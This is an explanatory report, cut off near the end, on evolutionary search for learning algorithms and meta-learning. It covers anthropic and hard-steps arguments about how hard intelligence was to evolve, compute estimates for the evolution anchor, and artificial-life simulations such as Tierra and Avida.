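# Evolutionary search for learning algorithms, and whether general intelligence needs one algorithm or many

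## What does it mean to search for a learning algorithm by evolution?

Machine learning is the branch of computer science that builds programs that improve with experience. People have nearly always designed the procedures by which those programs improve. Evolutionary search automates part of that design. A computer trains a learner with each procedure in a population of candidates, keeps the procedures whose learners did well, and replaces the rest with altered copies of those it kept. *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks* (Hospedales, Antoniou and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea of "learning to learn", a field now usually called meta-learning, to 1987. That year, Jürgen Schmidhuber described neural networks (programs whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights) that take their own weights as input and predict changes to them, and he proposed using evolutionary algorithms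 to find such networks.

Evolutionary search for learning algorithms is of practical interest because a better training procedure improves everything trained with it. Biology is another motivation. Natural selection produced the human brain and with it general intelligence, the ability to learn and act well across a very wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. This raises the question of whether a large enough search in simulated environments could do something similar, and what kind of algorithm it would find.

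### The algorithm and what it learns

A learning algorithm is a procedure that changes a system's behaviour or parameters in response to experience to improve its performance. This is close to a standard definition by the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, reproduced in Imperial College London's *Definitions of Machine Learning*, under which a program learns if its performance at some class of tasks, on some measure, improves with experience. A learning algorithm is therefore good only at certain tasks, by a certain measure, and given a certain amount of experience.

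A learning algorithm is different from the program it produces. A chess program takes a position and returns a move, while a training rule for chess takes a record of games and returns a better chess program. AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), used a fairly general training algorithm to produce specialized programs. The algorithm started from random play with only the rules of the game, and within 24 hours it had produced superhuman players of chess, shogi and Go. But a network trained for chess cannot play Go well, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), and the designers still had to build the network's input and output layers by hand for each game.

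People wrote AlphaZero's training algorithm. To search for a learning algorithm is to have a computer look for the thing that occupies that place.

### Two loops

Such a search puts one process of improvement inside another. In the inner loop a learner improves during its own training. The outer loop changes the learning algorithm according to how well such learners do. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) draws the line by what each loop works through: the inner loop goes over the examples of one task, the outer loop over a set of tasks. Hospedales and colleagues write the arrangement as one optimisation problem that contains another. In slightly simplified notation:

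Outer loop: find the ω that minimises Σᵢ M(θᵢ(ω), ω, Vᵢ)

Inner loop: θᵢ(ω) is the θ that minimises L(θ, ω, Dᵢ)

θ stands for the learner's weights and ω for everything about how it learns, which might be a single setting or a whole training rule. The inner line holds ω fixed and trains the learner on the data Dᵢ of task i to reduce the error L. The outer line compares values of ω by a second error, M, measured on data Vᵢ that the learner did not train on and summed over all the tasks. In practice, the inner loop seldom reaches a true minimum because training stops after a fixed number of steps. This gives a candidate that learns quickly an advantage over one that would do better with more training.

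The search usually discards the trained weights after each inner run. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) compares this with biology and calls the inner loop nonheritable, meaning that what an individual learns affects its fitness, but only the outer loop passes anything on. Children, for example, inherit a brain that can learn words, but they have to learn the words themselves.

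The meanings of "inner" and "outer" vary in the literature. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, uses them one level lower than this report does in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. In his example of a program that learns PacMan, the inner algorithm is the finished player, which looks at the screen and chooses moves, and the outer algorithm is the learning algorithm that edits the player. A search over learning algorithms adds a level above both, which is the outer loop as defined above.

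### One round of evolution

Researchers must first define the search space, the set of candidates that the search can express. It can be as narrow as one number. In *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Co-Reyes and Miao (2021) search a wider space of loss functions, the formulas for error that training is meant to minimize. They apply these to reinforcement learning (RL), which is learning to act from rewards received in an environment. In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) search a still wider space of small programs, each with separate parts for setting up the memory, making predictions and learning from the correct answers.

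The search begins with a population of candidate algorithms. Real and colleagues started with empty programs. Co-Reyes and Miao kept a population of about 300 and, to save computation, included human-designed algorithms from the start.

Each candidate then needs a fitness, the score by which the outer loop compares it with the others. To get this score, the computer trains a learner with the candidate and measures how well the learner performs. Fitness can differ from the signal that the learner learns from. Gwern Branwen's essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes agents that DeepMind trained to play capture-the-flag in teams in the video game Quake. Within a match, an agent learned from points for flags and attacks. Between matches, the outer loop compared the 30 agents by whether they won and adjusted the internal rewards they learned from. An agent can collect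 plenty of points while its team loses, and a search that scored agents by points would have favored such agents.

To select a parent, Real and colleagues usually drew ten programs at random and chose the one with the best score. They made room for its child by removing the oldest program in the population, however well it had scored, so a good program's code could last only in its descendants.

The child has to differ from its parent, or nothing new would appear. Mutation makes a random change to one candidate. In AutoML-Zero, that meant inserting or deleting an instruction, rewriting one of the three parts at random, or altering one detail of an instruction, such as a constant. Crossover, which is optional, mixes two candidates, for instance by replacing a piece of one formula with a piece of another. Real and colleagues made a preliminary attempt at crossover, but it did not help. The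 round then starts again. Co-Reyes and Miao saw good loss functions appear after 20,000 to 50,000 mutations, which took about three days.

The computer never determines why a candidate did well. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes evolution as using only models and outcomes, with none of the decisions in between. This makes evolution wasteful, but it also lets it work on anything that can be run and scored.

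### Three rules and two tasks

An example small enough to work by hand shows most of this. The task is to find the number w that makes (w−3)² as small as possible, starting from w=0 and taking five steps. The learner is not given the answer, which is 3. It can only measure the curve's slope, 2(w−3), at its current value of w.

A population might contain three rules. Two are gradient steps, which move downhill by the slope times a step size, 0.1 for one and 0.4 for the other. The third moves downhill by a fixed 0.1, regardless of the slope. Fitness is the distance from 3 after five steps, and smaller is better.

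With step size 0.1, each step removes a fifth of the remaining distance, which leaves 3 × 0.8⁵, or about 0.98, after five steps. With step size 0.4, each step removes four fifths, and w goes through 2.4, 2.88, 2.976 and 2.995 to 2.999. The fixed-step rule has only reached 0.5 by then. Selection would keep the 0.4 rule because it ends closest to 3.

On the curve 4(w−3)², the answer is still 3, but the slope is four times as steep, so the 0.4 rule jumps from 0 to 9.6. It then jumps back to about −11.5, and each step lands further from the answer than the one before.

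| Rule | Distance left on (w−3)² | Distance left on 4(w−3)² |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient step, size 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.001 |
| Gradient step, size 0.4 | 0.001 | 155 |
| Fixed step of 0.1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The 0.4 rule is the best of the three on one task and the worst on the other. A search that used only the first curve would have bred from this rule, and the scores would not have shown its weakness on the other task.

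Scoring every rule on both curves changes the outcome. The average remaining distance from the answer is about 0.49 for step size 0.1, 2.5 for the fixed step and 77 for step size 0.4, so the 0.1 rule becomes the parent. Suppose a mutation doubles its step size to 0.2. The child finishes about 0.23 from the answer on either curve, which is worse than the best rule for that curve, but its average is better than that of all three original rules. No mutation of the step size can produce Newton's method, which divides the slope by the curvature and would land on 3 in a single step on both curves. Newton's method is outside the search space because these rules never compute the curvature.

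The same thing happens in full-sized searches. When Real and colleagues scored programs on a single task, whose answers came from a fixed neural network, evolution copied that network's formula and wrote its weights into the program as constants, so the program scored perfectly without learning anything. When they used many tasks, up to 100, each with different weights, memorising no longer worked, and evolution produced code for backpropagation, the standard method for working out how each weight contributed to an error. In another experiment, they varied only the length of training. When training had to be short, the evolved programs took smaller and smaller steps as it went on in all 30 runs. With ten times as many passes through the data, this happened in only 3 of 30 runs.

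Hospedales and colleagues use the term meta-overfitting for cases where what the outer loop learned on its training tasks does not carry over to new ones. They find this relatively common, especially when there are few training tasks. The choice of environments therefore strongly influences which algorithm the search produces.

### What sets the cost

The cost of a search depends on the size of the search space, the price of one evaluation and the noise in the score.

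A larger search space can contain better algorithms, but they are harder to find. In the AutoML-Zero space, Real and colleagues found that acceptable programs for fitting a straight-line relationship turned up about once in 10 million random tries, even after they had narrowed the space. For other simple tasks, the rate could fall to one in 10¹².

They could search at such odds because their tasks were so small that one processor core could evaluate 2,000 to 10,000 candidates a second. Evaluating reinforcement learning (RL) algorithms takes far more compute, because each candidate has to train an agent in a simulator. Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *RLDiscover*, estimate that fully evaluating 230 candidate RL algorithms would take about 1,330 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), or nearly six per candidate.

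Even a full evaluation may be a poor measure of an algorithm, because training involves chance. Li and colleagues evolved several programs, including one for a task in which a simulated robot arm picks up an object and places it. In three runs that differed only in their random seed, this program scored 2.9, 2887.3 and 3.9. Its average is 141 times the 6.8 scored by the algorithm they started from, but it scored below 6.8 in two of the three runs, so a search that tried it only once would most likely have discarded it.

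The obvious remedy is to repeat every run, but that multiplies the computation required. Li and colleagues instead gave each candidate a short trial and fully trained only a few finalists, which reduced the total to about 87 GPU-hours. However, a short trial can eliminate an algorithm that starts slowly and ends well. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran each search only once because of the computation involved, so their comparisons don't show how much a search's result would vary between attempts.

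A search can also get by with fewer evaluations if it proposes better candidates, and there are three main ways to propose them. The first is to change a candidate at random and then score the result. Evolution strategies are one example. They make small random changes to a list of numbers, then move the list in the direction of the changes that scored well. The second is to use meta-gradients, which are calculated to show which small change to the learning rule would have improved the learner's final performance. The third is to give a language model the code and scores of earlier candidates and have it write a new one.

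### One algorithm or many

Co-Reyes and Miao describe the long-term goal of reinforcement learning research as "a single general purpose learning algorithm". Whether general intelligence needs such an algorithm involves two separate questions. The first, about composition, is whether a generally intelligent system runs on a single learning algorithm or a collection of specialised ones. Byrnes, for example, pictures the brain as one subsystem that runs a particular learning algorithm and another that, among many other things, calculates the rewards the first learns from. The second, about alternatives, is whether only one algorithm is enough for general intelligence or several essentially different ones could each be enough. Answering one question doesn't settle the other. The human brain might run on a single algorithm while a machine reaches general intelligence with a quite different one.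 It is also possible that every generally intelligent system needs the same collection of algorithms.

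## What does natural evolution show about how hard the search would be?

Natural selection is the only search known to have produced general intelligence. It had no designer or plan, so its success seems encouraging for anyone who hopes to repeat it on a computer. How encouraging it is depends on whether general intelligence evolved on Earth by luck, and on how much computation a repeat would need.

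### The argument from evolution

The roboticist Hans Moravec has argued since the 1970s that animal minds should give engineers confidence, much as birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it. The philosopher David Chalmers later wrote the argument out as premises and a conclusion. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, quote his version, which runs roughly as follows:

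1. Evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical, non-miraculous means.
2. If evolution can do that, people can probably produce human-level artificial intelligence before long.
3. Therefore, people can probably produce human-level artificial intelligence before long.

Nobody in this debate disputes the first premise. The second could be true for different reasons. Evolution might be evidence of how hard the problem is. If a blind process solved it, it can't be extremely hard, and engineers should be able to solve it their own way. Shulman and Bostrom call this the argument from problem difficulty. It relies on an assumption about engineers' abilities, and evolution can't support that assumption. In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman gives fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as examples of things that are hard for evolution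 but fairly easy for a modern civilization, because people can plan and use theory. These examples don't show whether intelligence is another such case.

Alternatively, engineers could copy evolution's method. According to the argument from evolutionary algorithms, a computer that ran as much variation and selection as nature did would get comparable results. This approach requires computing power rather than insight, and it is the one that applies directly to a search for learning algorithms.

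Both versions assume that intelligence was not exceptionally hard to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate by Eric Baum that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have lived on Earth. The number of possible genomes is vastly larger. A human genome stores about 750 megabytes of information, and the number of different files of that size has more than a billion digits. Evolution can't have found the human brain by trying genomes at random, so it must have relied on a series of improvements, each reachable from the one before, with perhaps some very lucky jumps.

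Shulman and Bostrom describe two extreme possibilities. In one, a smooth path leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life. In the other, workable designs are so rare and isolated that only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life ever produces human-level intelligence.

### Why success on Earth may prove little

The fact that intelligence evolved on Earth does not rule out the unlucky extreme. Suppose that intelligence arises on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. The inhabitants of that planet would still find that evolution had produced their ancestors, just as people on Earth do. This is an observation selection effect, because only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to observe the outcome.

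Shulman compares intelligence with sonar. The existence of sonar in bats and dolphins is good evidence that it is not ridiculously hard to evolve, because people could just as well have found themselves on a planet without it. The existence of intelligence on Earth is not evidence of the same kind, because people could only have found themselves on a planet where intelligence had evolved.

How much evidence remains depends on how we should reason from our own existence, which philosophers have not settled. The two best-known rules give different answers. Suppose, for example, that a million planets have life, and that intelligence evolves on 1,000 of them under the hypothesis Easy but on only one under Hard. All civilizations have the same number of members, and an observer thinks the two hypotheses are equally likely before she considers her own existence.

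Under the self-sampling assumption, she should reason as if she were a random pick from all the observers in her reference class, the set of observers she counts herself among. If that class is the members of civilizations, every observer in it finds that intelligence evolved on their planet, whether Easy or Hard is true. Her observation was certain either way, so the odds stay at 1 to 1.

Under the self-indication assumption, her existence also favors hypotheses with more observers like her. Easy has 1,000 times as many, so the odds become 1,000 to 1 and her confidence in Easy rises to 99.9%.

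Evidence from sonar works differently under self-sampling. Shulman considers one theory on which sonar evolves on 1% of planets and another on which it evolves on 90%. If sonar doesn't affect whether a planet develops a civilization, a randomly chosen observer is 90 times as likely to find it on their planet under the second theory. Finding bats, which use sonar, therefore multiplies the odds in favor of the second theory by 90.

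### What follows under each rule

Under self-indication, the possibility of bad luck barely weakens the evolutionary argument. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that even if other evidence made their unlucky extreme a trillion trillion times more probable than the smooth path, someone who accepted self-indication should still bet ten billion dollars against one cent that the unlucky extreme is false.

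The rule does not favor the view that intelligence evolves as easily as possible. If intelligence usually arose quickly, few observers would find themselves on a planet where it took 4.5 billion years. If it were very common, aliens might have settled Earth before humans appeared, or we might at least see them. Shulman and Bostrom therefore allow that intelligence could be some orders of magnitude (factors of ten) rarer than once per solar system.

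Drawing such strong conclusions from so little evidence is a reason to doubt the rule. The rule also implies that anyone who gives even the slightest probability to there being infinitely many observers like us must become certain that they exist. Shulman and Bostrom think that defenders of the rule who are willing to accept this will find the evolutionary argument well supported, and that others will want a rule that gives more weight to the facts of biology.

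Self-sampling is such a rule. Under it, the fact that humans evolved is not evidence that intelligence is easy to evolve, but an observer can still learn from when humans evolved and what else evolved alongside them. Shulman and Bostrom find this evidence mixed, with perhaps moderate support for the view that intelligence was not exceedingly hard to evolve.

### Where the improbable steps could be

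Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and the expanding Sun should make it uninhabitable in a little over a billion years. Humans therefore appeared about four fifths of the way through the habitable period.

The physicist Brandon Carter inferred from this that the time intelligence typically takes to evolve is probably far longer than Earth's habitable period, so intelligence evolves on very few planets like Earth. Nothing in biology ties that time to the lifetime of a star, so it would be a coincidence if it were close to Earth's habitable period. If it were far shorter, people would probably have found themselves on a much younger planet.

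The same date limits how many improbable steps there can have been. The economist Robin Hanson explains this with a person who has one hour to open five locks, one after another, by trial and error. On average the locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours, and outsiders hear only of successes. In Hanson's example of a success, the two easiest locks take 0.005 and 0.09 hours, roughly as expected, while the other three take 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32. The three hard locks take similar times because anyone who succeeded must have opened them all quickly. Even a lock with an average time of a million years would typically take 0.2 or 0.3 hours in a successful attempt.

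Applied to evolution, a hard step is one that would on average take longer than the planet's whole habitable period. If a planet has to pass *n* such steps in order, the chance that it has finished by time *t* is proportional to *t* to the power *n*. Among planets that succeed within a total period *T*, the share that finish by time *t* is therefore

(*t*/*T*)ⁿ

With *t*/*T* at four fifths and one hard step, 80% of successful planets would have finished as early as Earth did. With seven hard steps the share is 0.8⁷, or 21%, which matches Hanson's figure. With 20 it is about 1%, and with 100 it is about two in ten billion, so luck can't have sped up evolution at hundreds of separate steps. Shulman concludes that there were probably between zero and seven hard steps.

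Hard steps also tend to be spread out over time, with similar gaps between them. The 6 million years since humans and chimpanzees shared an ancestor are about a thousandth of the habitable period, so Shulman and Bostrom infer with high confidence that at most one hard step occurred in that time. Shulman thinks it unlikely that more than one has occurred since the first primates, 55 to 85 million years ago.

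That would be useful to an engineer, since the origin of life and the first many-celled bodies are among the best candidates for hard steps, and a computer search can skip both. But the dates can't reveal one kind of bad luck. Nervous systems might appear quickly on most planets, but usually in a form that could never scale up to human intelligence, and whichever form came first might occupy the available niches for good. Few planets would then produce intelligence, but those that did would produce it at the usual time. Shulman and Bostrom add that engineers could reach a similar dead end, though people are better than evolution at abandoning an approach.

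### Crows, elephants and octopuses

Other clever animals provide a different kind of evidence. Humans and octopuses last shared an ancestor at least 560 million years ago, a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. The last ancestor humans shared with crows lived about 300 million years ago, and the last one shared with elephants about 100 million years ago. Yet octopuses use tools and communicate by sight. A crow named Betty, without any training, bent a straight wire into a hook to pull a bucket of food out of a tube. Shulman and Bostrom, who review this evidence, also mention a case for ranking elephants with the non-human great apes, based partly on elephants' tool use and sense of number.

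The selection effect guarantees that people will find every step towards intelligence among their own ancestors, but not that they will find the same abilities in an octopus. If memory and flexible learning had required extraordinary luck, they would probably have evolved only once. They instead evolved several times from a wormlike ancestor, which counts against a very improbable step between early nervous systems and brains like a crow's.

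This assumes that the abilities rely on the same underlying mechanisms. Octopus brains might run on algorithms that work well at their present size but can't be extended, just as a chess program can beat any human without being a step towards general intelligence. The argument therefore depends partly on how bird and octopus brains are built.

Extraordinary luck could still have played a role in two places. The first is the shared ancestor. Nervous systems evolved only once, so any luck in their design would benefit every descendant. Eyes are a similar case. They evolved in many lineages and look very different, but all of them use opsins, light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor already had. Perhaps the early neuron had some unnoticed property that made larger brains possible. This is the more worrying possibility for a search that starts from artificial neurons, because the simplified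 neuron might lack that property.

The difficulty could also lie between crow-level and human-level intelligence. The fact that only one species has reached human level is weak evidence that this step is hard, because the first species to get there may take over the niche and eliminate its closest rivals, as humans did with the other hominids. In that case, most civilizations would find that no other species on their planet had reached their level, whether the step was hard or easy.

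### How much computation did evolution use?

Even if evolution needed no great luck, it had an entire planet and a very long time. The usual way to measure the size of this search is to estimate how much computation it would take to simulate all the nervous systems involved. Computation is counted in floating-point operations, each a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. Some estimates give operations per second and others give the total for the whole simulation, and the two are easy to confuse.

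Shulman and Bostrom assume that 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time and that each has 10⁵ neurons, as many as a fruit fly. This is a high figure, because most small insects have only a few thousand. The result is 10²⁴ neurons, which they multiply by ten to cover birds, mammals, small crustaceans and all other animals. Humans add little to the total, because before agriculture there were fewer than 10⁷ of them, with fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons combined.

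The computation needed to simulate a neuron depends on how detailed the model is. A very simple model needs about 1,000 operations per simulated second, and one that reproduces the neuron's electrical behavior needs 1.2 million. More detailed models need up to 10,000 times more than the electrical model, while models that treat groups of neurons together can need only about one operation per neuron per simulated second. Nervous systems are less than a billion years old, so Shulman and Bostrom use a billion years as a round upper bound.

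They then estimate that a computer would need to perform 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second to get through all of this in one year, although the factors they list yield about 10³⁴ at the low end. The fastest supercomputer of the time managed 10¹⁶. Computers were becoming ten times more powerful every 6.7 years or so, and another century at that pace would have raised the top speed to about 10³¹.

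The best-known later estimate comes from Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train a "transformative" AI, one that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She compared six possible answers, each tied to a biological quantity. The largest, which she calls the evolution anchor, is the computation performed in all animal brains from the first neurons to modern humans.

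Her typical ancestor is something like a nematode, a tiny worm, rather than an insect. She assumes 10²¹ such animals alive at any time, each performing 10⁴ operations per second, which is in line with the roughly 7,500 connections in the nervous system of a well-studied species. Together they perform 10²⁵ operations per second. The first neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, which she rounds to 10¹⁶ seconds, so the total is 10⁴¹ operations. She estimates that today's seven billion or so humans would add about 7×10²⁴ operations per second, nearly as much as the worms, but the human population has been that large for only a tiny fraction of evolutionary time.

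Put in the same units, the two estimates look like this:

| | Shulman and Bostrom | Cotra |
|---|---|---|
| Nervous systems alive at once | 10²⁵ neurons, mostly in insects | 10²¹ worm-like animals |
| Operations per second for each | 1 to 10¹⁰ per neuron | 10⁴ per animal |
| Operations per second in total | 10²⁵ to 10³⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| Duration in seconds | 3×10¹⁶ | 10¹⁶ |
| Total operations | 3×10⁴¹ to 3×10⁵¹ | 10⁴¹ |

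Cotra's figure is just below the bottom of the older range. This agreement depends on a simple model of a neuron being enough. Simulating Shulman and Bostrom's neurons with that model, at 1,000 operations per second for each neuron, would take 3×10⁴⁴ operations in all. Cotra treats her figure of 10⁴¹ as the middle of a distribution so wide that an error by a factor of 100,000 would not be surprising.

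### Bodies, surroundings and failed planets

Neither estimate includes the animals' bodies or the world they lived in. Evolution had both for free, but a simulation has to compute them.

This could matter a great deal because the brains in Cotra's count are small. Elsewhere in her report, she expects that running an environment will take much less computation than running the learner inside it. That is reasonable for a learner the size of a human brain, but much less so for a worm that needs only 10,000 operations per second. If simulating the worm's body and its patch of soil took a million operations per second, the total would rise from 10⁴¹ to about 10⁴³, and the body and soil would account for nearly all of it.

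*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) collects criticisms of Cotra's figure and finds enormous disagreement about how much computation simulating the environment would add. The least demanding environment on its list adds between 5×10²⁷ and somewhat over 4×10²⁹ operations, which is negligible next to 10⁴¹. The most demanding simulates the whole Earth molecule by molecule and takes 10⁶⁰. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours trying to work out how crude a world could be and still give rise to intelligence, and made little progress. The deeper problem they noticed is that an estimate for a smaller, simpler world would rest on a guess about how much computation evolution might have taken, rather than on what it actually took.

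One way around this is to base the estimate on energy instead of neuron counts. Ege Erdil, one of the critics on their list, assumed that nature computes as efficiently as physics allows and got 10⁴⁵ operations. Ahuja and Schmidt assumed the efficiency of a human brain and got 6×10⁴⁰, or 2×10⁴⁰ with the efficiency of the whole human body. They prefer the lowest figure as an upper bound. But changing the efficiency assumption changed the estimate by more than four orders of magnitude, so it is hard to treat any of these figures as a firm limit.

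Shulman and Bostrom doubt that a realistic world is necessary. Unlike nature, an artificial world could be designed to produce intelligence, rewarding abstract reasoning directly rather than fast reflexes or sharp eyesight. They also think a test could plausibly measure an animal's competence with far fewer operations than it takes to simulate its brain for a lifetime.

The estimate also depends on how lucky evolution was on Earth. If only one planet in a million with Earth's resources produces intelligence, a simulation would need about a million attempts on average, which would raise the estimate from 10⁴¹ to 10⁴⁷. Ahuja and Schmidt list a correction of up to this size for selection effects. A search that began with working nervous systems would have to repeat only the improbable steps that came after them.

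### The distance from today's training runs

As of July 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends, was Grok 4's, at about 5×10²⁶ operations. Larger runs may have taken place, since AI companies don't always disclose enough for an estimate. At the rate Cotra's worms compute, Grok 4's total is equivalent to 50 seconds of evolution.

The evolution anchor is 2×10¹⁴ times larger. Epoch estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown by a factor of about five each year since 2020, with a plausible range of four to six. At that rate, closing the gap would take a little over 20 years. It would take 24 years if the factor were four and about 18 if it were six.

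Such growth may not last that long. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training runs. Runs can't keep getting longer indefinitely, and Epoch says that overall growth could slow after 2027 if this trend ends, unless developers compensate with more chips. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), blogger Scott Alexander's retrospective on Cotra's forecast, uses a growth rate of 3.6 times a year, also from Epoch. That rate would lengthen the wait to nearly 26 years.

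Cotra estimates that training AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft, cost about $1 million for 10²³ operations. At that price, the evolution anchor would cost $10²⁴, about ten billion times what the world economy produces in a year. Cheaper computation or a search that needs fewer operations would have to close almost all of that gap.

### Can a better search skip most of the work?

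Nature's search was probably wasteful. Evolution did not select for intelligence directly. A larger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, and in a dangerous environment an animal may not live long enough to benefit from its ability to learn. Much selection went into other things, such as the ongoing contest between parasites and immune systems. Evolution also kept producing mutations that had always been lethal. Shulman and Bostrom think that engineers could avoid most of this waste, and could make the tests gradually harder so that the search did not get stuck.

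Cotra adds that the number of animals alive depended on the food supply, and she suspects it was far larger than an efficient search would need. Survival was also a noisy test of intelligence, since a clever animal can die in a flood, whereas a simulation can measure intelligence directly.

Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, describes another source of waste. Nearly all of the learning in evolutionary history took place within animals' lifetimes, and nearly all of it was lost when they died. A computer can copy a trained network, so a search need not start every learner from scratch. However, inherited knowledge would make it harder to tell whether a learner did well because of its learning algorithm or because of what it inherited.

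These savings would have to total 14 orders of magnitude to bring 10⁴¹ operations within reach of the largest known training run. Shulman and Bostrom say the savings could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and they see no good basis even for a rough estimate. They doubt the savings are large enough for the argument from evolutionary algorithms to succeed.

Another estimate in Cotra's report, the "genome anchor", better suits a search for learning algorithms, because evolution searched through compact genomes rather than finished brains, and the brains that grew from those genomes still had to learn. The estimate assumes that a training run needs to find only as many numbers as the human genome has bytes, about 7.5×10⁸, and that each trial lasts between one and 32 years of the learner's own time. For a learner that uses 10¹⁶ operations per second, the total is about 3×10³³ operations. That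 is about 30 million times less computation than the evolution anchor requires, and at today's rate of growth, the largest known training runs would reach it in about ten years.

She gave this estimate a weight of only 10% because it requires a way to describe a huge brain in very few numbers and a search method that works on such a description. Researchers in 2020 had neither. She also applied the same reasoning to a much smaller system, about a tenth the size of a mouse brain. It implied that about $2.25 million should have been enough to train such a system to learn new video games as quickly as people do, but nobody had managed this at the time.

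Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an AI alignment researcher, questions whether simplifying the simulated world would really reduce the computation needed. Simplifying it means leaving things out, and nobody knows which parts of nature's variety were important. He thinks evolution had far richer kinds of competition and feedback than a program that plays a game against a copy of itself. If so, a search that left out the parasites, the weather and most of the animals might use fourteen orders of magnitude less computation but produce only good game players.

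The AutoML-Zero experiments give both sides some support on a tiny scale. A single task was too poor an environment and led only to memorization, but the varied tasks that led to backpropagation did not resemble the natural world. However, backpropagation is far from general intelligence, and the researchers already knew what a good result would look like.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI safety, rejected this whole approach to estimating in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. According to *Biological Anchors* (2022), Alexander's earlier review of the dispute, Cotra's report gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052, while Yudkowsky expected it sooner.

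He objects, in Alexander's paraphrase, that nobody knows how the brain uses computation or how the first human-level AI will use it, and that there is no reason to expect the two to match. Airplanes, for example, don't flap their wings as birds do. Telescopes form images the same way eyes do, but on such a different scale that the comparison is useless for predicting what a telescope can see. By the same reasoning, the number of operations in all the worms that ever lived is no guide to how many a well-designed AI will need.

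This objection is convincing against using evolution to predict how much computation the search would actually need, but not against using it as an upper bound. If evolution could produce intelligence with a certain amount of computation, then that amount is enough, even if a better method would need far less. Shulman uses evolution as an upper bound, and Cotra mostly does too. She gave a 90% probability that the amount of computation in the evolution anchor, or less, would be enough with the methods of 2020, but she gave only 10% to the evolution anchor itself. One of her reasons was that AlphaStar had used less computation than a single second of evolution. If evolution were the right guide to how much computation is needed, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the earliest animals with neurons.

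The upper bound of 10⁴¹ operations would be enough only if it included everything that evolution needed, but it leaves out bodies and surroundings. It also assumes that one planet's worth of attempts would suffice. Cotra's remaining 10% covers the possibility that the real requirement is higher.

Cotra's method has held up better since 2020 than her dates have. In his 2026 retrospective, Alexander finds that AI has improved fairly smoothly with computation, without the paradigm change that Yudkowsky expected to make such forecasts useless. Her largest mistake was to assume that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, when the figure he takes from Epoch is about 200%. With corrected growth rates, an updated version of her model points to around 2030, so Yudkowsky was apparently right that 2052 was too late.

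None of this tests the evolution anchor. Alexander notes that the forecast barely changes if one removes every anchor except the human brain working on tasks of hours to days. The progress he describes came from training networks that people designed, mostly on material that people had written, so it provides very little evidence about how much compute evolution alone would need to reach the same point.

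## What has evolved in simulated worlds?

Biologists and computer scientists have run evolution inside computers since at least the early 1990s, in a field called artificial life. In most of their simulated worlds, agents that gather enough resources make mutated copies of themselves, and the others die without offspring. Fitness is therefore success at reproducing, and no outer loop trains and scores candidates. The experiments are tiny compared with natural evolution, but they show what selection produces when nobody sets a goal, and how long it keeps producing anything new.

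### Tierra, Avida and Polyworld

Thomas Ray's Tierra (1991) began with one program, 80 instructions long, that could only copy itself. The copies competed for memory and processor time, and parasites soon appeared that reproduced by running other programs' copying code. Programs immune to the parasites evolved next, followed by programs that used the parasites to copy themselves. Ray had not designed any of these later programs. *Self-Organizing Intelligent Matter* (2021) says, however, that the process "eventually peters out".

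In *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, Standish tried to measure the complexity of evolved programs by counting the instructions in each that could not mutate without changing how the program interacted with others. Over a run of six billion instructions, programs grew to as many as 526 instructions but became no more complex. One of the first programs had 62 such instructions out of 80. A program from a little past the halfway point had 28 out of 397, so nearly all of its extra length had no effect on its interactions.

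Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created Avida in 1993. Its programs earn extra processor time for completing tasks such as adding two numbers, as *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* explains. Complexity increased when researchers set a sequence of such tasks, but *Some Techniques for the Measurement of Complexity in Tierra* repeats the common criticism that evolution in Avida stagnates unless researchers supply these tasks.

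Polyworld, which Larry Yaeger introduced in 1994, gave its creatures neural networks, vision and some ability to learn. In *Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity*, Yaeger, Griffith and Sporns (2011) found that natural selection did not consistently favor more complex networks, increasing their complexity under some conditions and holding it steady under others.

### A larger world without goals

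Those worlds were small by current standards. Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues ran much larger ones on modern graphics processors at Harvard's Kempner Institute (*The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, 2025). Their largest is a grid of 1024 by 1024 cells. Runs of this size started with 32,768 agents, and some grew past 60,000, although a picture in the institute's own account shows such a world with 10,000 (John, *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?*, 2026).

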